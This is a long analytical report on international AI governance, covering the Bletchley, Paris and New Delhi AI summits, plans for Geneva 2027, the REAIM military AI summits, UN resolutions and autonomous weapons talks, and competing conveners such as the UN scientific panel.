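The day before the Bletchley summit, news outlets reported an open letter to Sunak from more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and academics. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most. Others objected that too few countries took part. Only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda came from sub-Saharan Africa, and no African or Latin American country joined the session on testing.

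Britain argued in its defence that a first meeting had to be small to be useful, and that it had invited more than the usual allies. The signatories' combined population is more than half of the world's. This is a better defence of the declaration than of the process that followed, because the practical work stayed with the group of ten and the EU. 김 (2026) found in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* ("AI safety is also 'a league of their own': those with the technology make the rules") that discussion of AI safety was narrowing further, to the states and companies that own frontier models.

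The companies' influence is a more serious objection. They sat with heads of government on the second day, and the commitments they signed in Seoul extended a practice that three of them had already designed. Governments had reason to accept this in 2023, because companies had nearly all the expertise and hardly any state could test a frontier model. But none of the few civil society groups that attended the final session at Bletchley had standing comparable to that of the unions that counterbalance employers at the International Labour Organization. Four companies loosened their pledges in 2026 without needing anyone's permission.

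Critics also argued, with a good deal of evidence, that Britain had relabelled existing plans as results of the summit. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier in 2023, and Sunak announced it a week before the summit. The White House had its own programme, and several of the companies had promised the White House in July that they would test models before release. A summit can still bring such plans forward or make them harder to drop, but this is difficult to prove in any one case.

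The scientific report and most of the nine later frameworks are harder to attribute to causes other than the summits. Only the Seoul commitments had set a deadline for the frameworks. Carnegie's staff had argued before the Bletchley summit for an international panel of scientists, but the report began only when Britain commissioned it and the other governments at Bletchley agreed to take part.

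## The later AI summits: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted the fourth from 16 to 21 February 2026. No treaty or charter defined the series' purpose, so each host could choose its own subject. Both chose subjects broader than the safety of frontier AI and changed the event's name to match, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

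### A wider agenda in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron wanted France and the rest of Europe to catch up in AI. At the Paris summit he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion programme for Europe. Macron also called for simpler regulation, because investors found Europe too slow. His co-chair, Narendra Modi of India, spoke about making AI available to everyone, especially in the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

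France added jobs, energy, culture and the use of AI in the public interest to the agenda. Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. France also launched Current AI, a foundation with a $400 million endowment to pay for public datasets and open-source tools.

France had started on the new agenda well before Donald Trump's return to the White House, which came three weeks before the summit. A working group on AI governance met for seven months before the summit, according to its Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. It therefore began around July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Safety frameworks were one of its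 many subjects, which ranged from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

The summit's joint statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, is equally broad. Its priorities include access to AI for poorer countries, open and ethical systems, competition between companies, decent work and environmental sustainability. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. In the one paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

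As at Bletchley, diplomats had finished most of the work before the Paris summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had approved the EU's endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the opening. By then, governments with objections could do little except sign or stay out.

### The American and British refusals

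Fifty-eight states signed the Paris statement, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the first list of signatories, though some may simply not have been ready to sign.

Vice-President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech on the second day. "I am not here to talk about AI safety", he said, as quoted in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was in Paris. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other leaders against working with authoritarian regimes on AI, which most listeners took to mean China.

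The speech explained Washington's general attitude better than its objection to this text. Many people at the summit guessed that the problem was the language about diversity and inclusion. The Times reported on the first day that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention the United Nations, AI's environmental impact or existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it). If the report is right, France met only the condition on existential risk. The published text mentions the UN several times and has a passage on AI and the environment. France may therefore have given up a sentence about extreme risk and got nothing in return, although it may not have wanted one anyway. According to RUSI, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction.

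Britain had nearly the opposite complaint from the United States, which feared too much governance. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Changing the text to satisfy Britain on governance would probably have made it harder for France to win the American signature.

### India as host

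India was the first host from the Global South. Its government presented AI chiefly as a means of development and organised the summit around "people, planet and progress". The government also had commercial aims. An exhibition alongside the talks had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, Indian companies launched new models, and Microsoft said it was on track to spend $50 billion by 2030 on bringing AI to lower-income countries.

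About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and more than twenty sent their head of state or government. The chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. Critics noted that company executives had their own round table with government leaders, while unions and human rights groups had nothing equivalent.

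The New Delhi Declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and affordable access to computing. Its text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published with the list of endorsers, contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The endorsing governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives it describes, as the parties to the UN climate convention did with the Copenhagen Accord.

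India had nearly finished the wording more than a week before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February that differs from the final version only in small corrections. In the last days, India focused on gathering endorsements. It delayed the release by a day to get more, Aletihad (2026) reported, and announced 88. The list later grew to 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States, Britain and China.

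The United States still opposed global rules despite its endorsement. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). The United States had also withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report that month.

The difference between the two texts is the most likely explanation. The Paris statement referred to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and a UN dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi Declaration mentions none of these and does not contain the word "governance". India also had more to offer Washington that week than France had a year earlier. India and the United States signed a separate declaration on AI friendly to entrepreneurs, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains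 meant to counter China, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes.

Amba Kak helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, she argued that the American signature on the declaration showed that the industry had approved the agenda and that the agenda would not protect the public.

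Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is harder to reconcile with its earlier objections. It had rejected the Paris statement as vague on governance and security, but the New Delhi text said less about governance and hardly more about security. A plausible explanation is that Britain did not want to sign in Paris without the United States, which endorsed the New Delhi text.

India also announced two voluntary commitments by AI developers. Under one, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments will build datasets and tests to check how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. This matters somewhat for safety, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests in English may miss them in Hausa. But the commitment leaves the choice of tools and methods open and includes nothing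 like the Seoul promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous.

### What the three texts say about severe risk

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States endorsing, besides the EU | 28 | 58 | 90 |
| United States, Britain and China | All three | China only | All three |
| Dangers named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Risks of AI to information integrity" | None; only "potential security aspects" |
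| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | None; notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | None; recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Further work on safety | Shared scientific evidence and a follow-up summit | "Continue the work on AI transparency" | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

The number of endorsing states tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the language on severe risk disappeared. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its endorsers agree that secure and trustworthy AI is a foundation for trust, and that understanding security better "remains important".

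Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text revokes the Bletchley Declaration, and the Paris statement praises the Bletchley summit. However, a government that ignored the danger of a frontier model would not break anything it agreed to in New Delhi.

### The case that the series lost its purpose

Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary gives the fullest version of this argument. Britain had created the only high-level forum devoted to the most capable systems and their extreme risks. Other bodies, including the OECD, the G20 and several parts of the UN, were already dealing with AI's wider social effects. A summit on jobs, access and energy therefore adds another meeting to a crowded field and leaves the dangers of frontier AI without a forum of their own. The Paris statement lends his argument some support, because it lists about ten existing initiatives on the subjects it covers.

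The change came when several AI companies were predicting that, within a few years, AI systems could match people at most intellectual work. In Paris, participants had to organise their own presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was presented in a back room. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

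The Paris and New Delhi summits did not continue the deadlines that had linked one summit to the next. Paris had no formal session where governments could examine the safety frameworks that companies had published, as promised in Seoul, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration set a date for the next step. A company that later weakened its framework did not have to defend the change at a summit.

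### The case for a wider agenda

The opposing argument starts with the countries missing from Bletchley. Of the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi text, 43 had not taken part in Bletchley, either directly or as members of the EU. Ten states from sub-Saharan Africa endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley, and thirteen from Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with two. Most of these countries will use AI built elsewhere. A government in Mozambique or Bolivia may worry less about losing control of a frontier model than about AI being unaffordable or working badly in local languages. It may also suspect that safety rules written by the countries that produce AI will limit what it can buy or download.

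Such a government has no particular reason to adopt a norm that others wrote to address their own concerns. Like the World Bank's partners, states are presumably more willing to support what they helped design. Frontier safety may eventually need their support, because anyone can download an open model and run it in a country that has signed no agreement. Each government that stays out therefore weakens a rule against dangerous uses.

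A wider agenda also makes a bargain possible. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests partly on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI could offer poorer countries computing power and usable models in return for their help with safety rules.

The New Delhi summit brought together many of the parties to a possible exchange of access to AI for commitments on severe risk. Its declaration covers access at length but omits severe risk, so nobody gave anything in return. Wide endorsement is also less impressive when it requires nothing of the signatories. Of the 36 Paris signatories that had not attended Bletchley themselves, 21 were EU members, which the EU had already represented at Bletchley. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies,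 signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

The wider summits made the series more representative, but there is little sign so far that they made the new participants more willing to accept a safety norm. That would require a later host to put severe risk back into a text that these countries now regard as partly theirs. Ó hÉigeartaigh advises against trying, because he thinks mixing extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would confuse problems that are better handled separately and produce weak results on all of them. He recommends a narrower process on security, which he expects the United States to accept more readily, and suggests that a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could act as an intermediary.

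### A series that belongs to its hosts

Some of the people who worked on the first summits saw the risk of drift before the Paris meeting. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The memo's thirty authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on Bletchley, Yoshua Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees and several Chinese scholars. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

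They described a problem with two parts. The host decided the agenda and the guest list, and there was no permanent secretariat to keep records, track promises and remind the next host of them. The AI series began with a summit and had no institution behind it. The climate convention had a treaty and a secretariat before it had summits, so Denmark could run its 2009 conference badly but could not have changed its subject.

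The memo proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and bring together a fixed group of leading AI countries, with the main companies as participants or observers. Track 2 would cover the benefits of AI for the public, with a broader set of countries and an agenda chosen by the host. The memo compared several options for each of the remaining design questions.

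| Question | Options considered | Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; bidding; turns by region; joint hosting | Bids from Track 1 countries, with turns by region, decided two years ahead | Hosts for 2027 and 2028 known since February 2026 |
| Who does the administration? | The host; a small permanent team plus the host's staff; an independent secretariat | A small permanent team plus the host's staff | Swiss ministries are preparing the 2027 summit |
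| Who attends? | The host's choice; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; everyone | Two tracks | One broad event, with no separate core group in the Swiss plans |
| Who sets the agenda? | The host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts; a steering committee | Three successive hosts and a Track 1 committee, working from a plan for several years | The Swiss government set the 2027 theme |
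| How often? | Yearly with continuing work; every six months; yearly with interim meetings | Yearly, with interim meetings of ministers and experts | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

The recommendations closest to current practice are those that require hosts to give up nothing. The United Arab Emirates knew two years in advance that it would host in 2028, which gives it the preparation time the memo recommended. Successive hosts also work together. India co-chaired the Paris summit before running its own, and Switzerland prepared its offer to host in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). This cooperation resembles the memo's "troika" of past,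 present and future hosts, but hosts might well have done it without reading the memo. The proposals to take control of the summit's subject away from the host have made no visible progress.

Velasco and colleagues foresaw why in their memo. A government spends money and its leader's time on a summit largely because it can shape the event and be seen to lead it. Formal rules would make the series steadier but less attractive to host. They concluded that keeping governments committed mattered more than any particular structure.

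The New Delhi summit also highlights a weakness in their two-track plan. Track 1 would write the rules on severe risk, while everyone else discussed opportunities in Track 2. They proposed fifteen countries and the EU for Track 1, including China, India and the Emirates, which had no seat in Bletchley's smaller session, but no country in Africa or Latin America. This would have protected the safety agenda, but it would have repeated the exclusion that made a wider summit appealing.

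A committee might not have saved the safety agenda in 2025. The United States would have been a member, and within three weeks of taking office the Trump administration was telling other governments that safety was the wrong subject. A committee that decided by consensus could therefore have agreed on little, and excluding the United States would have left out a critical state. A secretariat could have done more modest work, such as publishing a list of the companies that had kept their Seoul promises. METR and other outside groups did that work instead, but they had no standing to ask a minister or an executive for an explanation in front of other governments.

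### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and has no leading frontier AI company to promote. This fits the Oxford memo's advice to favour neutral venues that both the United States and China will attend. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* notes that the summit will run alongside AI for Good, a yearly event run by the UN's telecommunications agency.

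The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is again a stated aim, though in general terms. Switzerland plans to hold a series of events called Road to Geneva in the months before the summit, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These events may partly serve the purpose of the interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues proposed, although those meetings were meant for a core group of ministers and experts.

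The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. She will help set the summit's direction, recruit senior participants and encourage initiatives that could come out of it. CERN is a collaboration of many governments, so she has experience getting them to agree on expensive technical projects. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

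Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, wants developing countries to take part fully and rules that work in practice, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported from a UN meeting in July. Two days later he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). That position should make it easier to keep the United States involved. The Swiss have deliberately left the programme open to new developments, so severe risks could still be added, but neither of the two priorities covers them.

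## Military AI: the summits begun by the Netherlands and South Korea

The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. Seoul hosted the second in September 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, hosted the third in February 2026. REAIM has kept its name and subject under every host, unlike the AI safety summits. However, the number of endorsing states has fallen for REAIM, while it has tripled for the AI safety series.

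### Why two middle powers called a meeting

Governments had discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one military power can block the start of treaty negotiations. The talks also covered only part of military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes autonomous weapons as "an important yet narrow field of application". Armies also use AI to recommend targets and courses of action to commanders. A weapon is not autonomous if an officer approves each target the software recommends, even if the officer has only seconds to check.

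The Netherlands and South Korea are middle powers with diplomatic weight, but they cannot impose an outcome on the United States, China or Russia. They could not change the CCW's consensus rule but could hold a meeting outside it. At a REAIM summit each government decides whether to endorse the final text, so a refusal means one fewer endorsement but does not block the text. The hosts could also invite the companies that develop most of the technology.

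DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, which called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit covered much more than the motion asked for, but in a much weaker legal form than a treaty. South Korea presumably also had commercial reasons for hosting, since Korean companies showed their military AI products in the hotel lobby at the Seoul summit.

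### From The Hague to A Coruña

About 2,000 people attended the REAIM summit in The Hague. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states endorsed the summit's Call to Action. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, put the number at more than 60. According to Courthouse News, another twenty states attended without signing that day, so about 80 states attended in total.

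| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing at the close | About 60 | 61 | 35 (45 on a later list) |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Did not take part | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Main request to states | Develop national principles | Keep humans responsible and involved, including in nuclear decisions | Test, review and document military AI systems |

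Most of the 25 points in REAIM (2023) begin with phrases like "we recognise" or "we acknowledge". The endorsers invited states to develop national frameworks and said they would work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with AI. Hardly any army would have had to change its conduct to comply. That probably helped the hosts get both the United States and China to endorse it, although China was already recommending working through the UN, as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported.

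The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action went somewhat further. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) lists the Blueprint's main principles, including compliance with international law, reliable systems and "appropriate human involvement". The Blueprint also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024). China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion, but did not support the text.

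In A Coruña the hosts tried to turn principles into procedures. The Pathways to Action, published by Spain and REAIM (2026), invites states to test systems for defined uses, carry out legal reviews of weapons that use AI, keep audit trails and report incidents. It also encourages each government to name a responsible official. For example, in 2023 the endorsers recognised that soldiers should understand the AI they use, while in 2026 they called for a structured training phase before anyone uses a system in operations. But states need only "consider" risk assessments, and the document omits the earlier sentence on nuclear weapons.

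Thirty-five of the 85 governments present endorsed the Pathways on the day. The list of endorsing governments in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, well short of the 61 in Seoul. The share of attending governments that gave their endorsement had already fallen between the first two summits, from about three quarters to under two thirds.

### Why the number fell

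Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) gives two explanations from people at the summit for governments' reluctance to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. Both the wording and the American government had changed since Seoul, so the signatory totals alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

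The United States co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but after a change of administration it voted against a similar one in November 2025. It was therefore already turning away from international statements on military AI before it had to decide on the Pathways, and milder wording would probably not have won its endorsement.

China had stopped endorsing the summit documents in Seoul, where the text was less specific. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator, Jin, who thinks China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would lock in the West's technological lead. Jin's explanation is nearly the opposite of Afina's, though both may be right about different governments.

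Specific wording better explains why smaller states didn't endorse, but fear of Russia may also have mattered. Five of the EU's 27 members are missing from the Spanish list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia. However, Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and did endorse.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rival armies might both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each gains by racing whatever the other does. That makes a convener's job harder than in Granovetter's model, where a state will join once enough others have. In a prisoner's dilemma, no number of other adopters is enough to make a state join, and a joint pledge fails unless each side can check on the other or punish a breach.

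This dilemma applies to steps that slow an army down, such as giving an officer more time to reject a target. Most of the Pathways does not create it, because an army that tests its software and trains its soldiers gets weapons that work better, whether or not its enemy does the same.

The REAIM hosts kept the same subject and asked more of governments at each summit, whereas France and India asked less at the AI safety summits and gained endorsers. Part of REAIM's continuity may come from UNIDIR, which has advised successive hosts (UNIDIR, 2026) and so does some of the work of a secretariat, which the AI safety summits lack. Kenya, which endorsed the Pathways, will host the fourth summit in April 2027.

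### An American declaration and a UN resolution

The United States used the Hague summit to present its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is also voluntary, but it addresses only governments and contains ten measures for their armed forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, stresses that endorsing states are supposed to have their militaries adopt the principles, as well as take a political position.

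Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month the State Department brought 161 participants from 60 countries to a meeting that planned three working groups, which the United States would chair with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal. The declaration gave Washington a way to spread its own military's approach without submitting it to the hosts in The Hague. But it also depends heavily on Washington, which now votes against UN talks on military AI and so is unlikely to recruit many more endorsers.

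The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which had never considered military AI before 2024. The Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on such subjects are not binding. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI cover only civilian uses, so the resolution on military AI did not duplicate their work.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
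|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the rest from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia voted against all four. China did not oppose the 2025 resolution on military AI or abstain, which fits its stated preference for the UN. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime".

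The first resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General on governments' views. The second called a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, open to every state and to companies, academics and campaigners. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. The United States stayed away, Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a South Korean government report from early November, announced that the resolution had passed again, which at that time of year normally means it had passed in committee.

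About 167 states are willing to vote to discuss military AI, and 45 have endorsed a list of procedures for it. The larger number shows only that the subject is now on the UN's agenda, which is still the clearest result of the summits. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, wrote the UN resolution, and it survived the loss of American support.

### The autonomous weapons talks in 2026

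The older talks also made some progress. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons in September 2026. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments in favour. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a treaty mandate. The parties instead told the expert group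 to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views are defensible, because the group may now draft an instrument rather than just hold more discussions, but any party can still refuse to make it law once it is drafted. The compromise resembles Brazil's handling of the fossil fuel roadmap at Belém.

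### What changed in practice

Governments have adopted policies on military AI since 2023, but it is hard to credit the summits with them. The Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons shortly before the Hague summit, so American policy shaped the international texts more than the reverse. The Pathways include legal reviews, but a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. A state that reviews an AI weapon in 2027 may simply be meeting that duty.

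Human control over nuclear launch has a similar history. The United States, Britain and France promised it in a joint 2022 paper, in nearly the same words that the Seoul summit later used. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, so China evidently did not object to the principle itself. The two leaders could agree on it without a middle power present, though the earlier discussion may have made agreement easier.

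The 2025 vote on nuclear command also suggests that a state's signature is an unreliable guide to its policy. Mexico's resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France voted against it, a year after endorsing such control in Seoul. They may have objected to linking the demand to nuclear disarmament, or to the precedent of the General Assembly instructing nuclear powers, more than to human control itself.

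Conduct in war is harder still to judge. Klare reports that American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during the strikes of February to April 2026. The United States had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, under which humans stay responsible for such decisions. An officer who approves a recommended target meets that standard on paper, but only the armed forces can check whether the officer had the time and information to reject it. None of the three summits required endorsers to report on how they apply the principles. The Pathways encourages governments to share information "where consistent with national security", so each government can still choose to share nothing.

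Administrative steps are the easiest to check before the Kenyan summit. Outsiders could count how many of the 45 endorsers have named a responsible official or published their method for reviewing weapons. As with the coal alliance, it would be better to compare the endorsers with similar states that did not endorse.

### A treaty or voluntary principles

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war are based on the assumption that a person decides whether to attack. They want rules on which weapons are forbidden and how much control a human must keep. An army could follow every recommendation in the Pathways and still deploy a weapon that selects and kills people on its own, as long as it had tested the weapon, reviewed it and kept good records. A treaty could prohibit that weapon, and other states could then call its use a violation.

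One argument for voluntary principles is that they can cover the software that advises commanders, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out and which may affect more decisions than the weapons do. Principles are also easier to revise as the technology changes, and companies can help write them. The United States prefers non-binding norms for autonomous weapons, while Russia holds that existing law is enough, which would make both a treaty and new principles unnecessary.

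The strongest practical argument for voluntary principles used to be that the largest military powers would accept them. The United States and China both endorsed the text in The Hague, but by February 2026 neither would endorse even a voluntary one. The hosts had therefore given up legal force and still failed to keep the support of the critical states.

That does not make a treaty without those states a good substitute. An army that gives up weapons able to react faster than a person may lose to one that keeps them. Supporters often point to the land mine ban, which spread without the United States or Russia, but that ban has weakened under the same kind of pressure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

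If the expert group does not reach consensus on its draft in 2028, the draft's supporters could take it to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or call their own conference, as the campaign against land mines did. Either route could produce a binding text, though the United States, Russia, India and Israel would probably not join.

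## The United Nations, China, the United States and France as competing conveners on AI

A government that dislikes what one forum is doing can take the subject to another. The Netherlands and South Korea did this when they started REAIM outside the weapons convention and later brought military AI to the UN General Assembly. By 2026 civilian AI had several rival conveners besides the hosts of the AI summits. The UN, China, the United States and France each convened governments or companies, and they disagreed about what the rules should be and who should write them.

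### Changing forums

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how dissatisfied states use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. They can move a subject to an existing institution that suits them better ("regime shifting") or found a new one ("competitive regime creation"). They often threaten to leave the old institution while they do this.

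Trade in genetically modified crops is an example of regime shifting. World Trade Organization rules generally require a country that bans a food import to show scientific evidence of a risk. The EU wanted to restrict these crops before the evidence was complete. It found a more favorable forum in the UN biodiversity convention, whose members agreed in Montreal in 2000 on a biosafety protocol that allows more caution. The usual example of competitive regime creation is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded after years of complaining about its small share of the votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

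Changing forums reduces cooperation while governments disagree about where to meet. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that this loss can make the move useful. A group that accepts the loss shows it is serious about changing the old institution, so the institution's defenders may offer concessions, and everyone can end up cooperating more than before.

That argument works less well for AI. A bank needs capital and a protocol needs ratification, but a government can call a meeting on AI and publish a declaration within weeks, with little expense or effort, so other governments learn little about its resolve. Morse and Keohane were also writing about challenges to established institutions, and frontier AI has no such institution. Its conveners are competing to create the first one or to prevent its creation.

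### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's main advantage as a convener is that nearly every state is already a member. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies on AI through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). One is a scientific panel of forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that brings together existing research. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*, the experts have to declare any conflicts of interest, and the co-chairs they choose must represent richer and poorer countries alike. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the report and compare policies.

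António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the UN panel would supply "what's been missing – rigorous, independent scientific insight". The governments at Bletchley had already commissioned something similar, the International AI Safety Report. The two overlap, but the safety report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers opportunities and social effects. The panel answers to a body in which every developing country has a vote, so those countries may find its findings easier to accept.

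No state asked for a vote on the resolution in August 2025. In February 2026, however, the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation argued that governing AI was not the UN's business. That objection could have stopped the panel under a consensus rule, but it had no practical effect in the Assembly.

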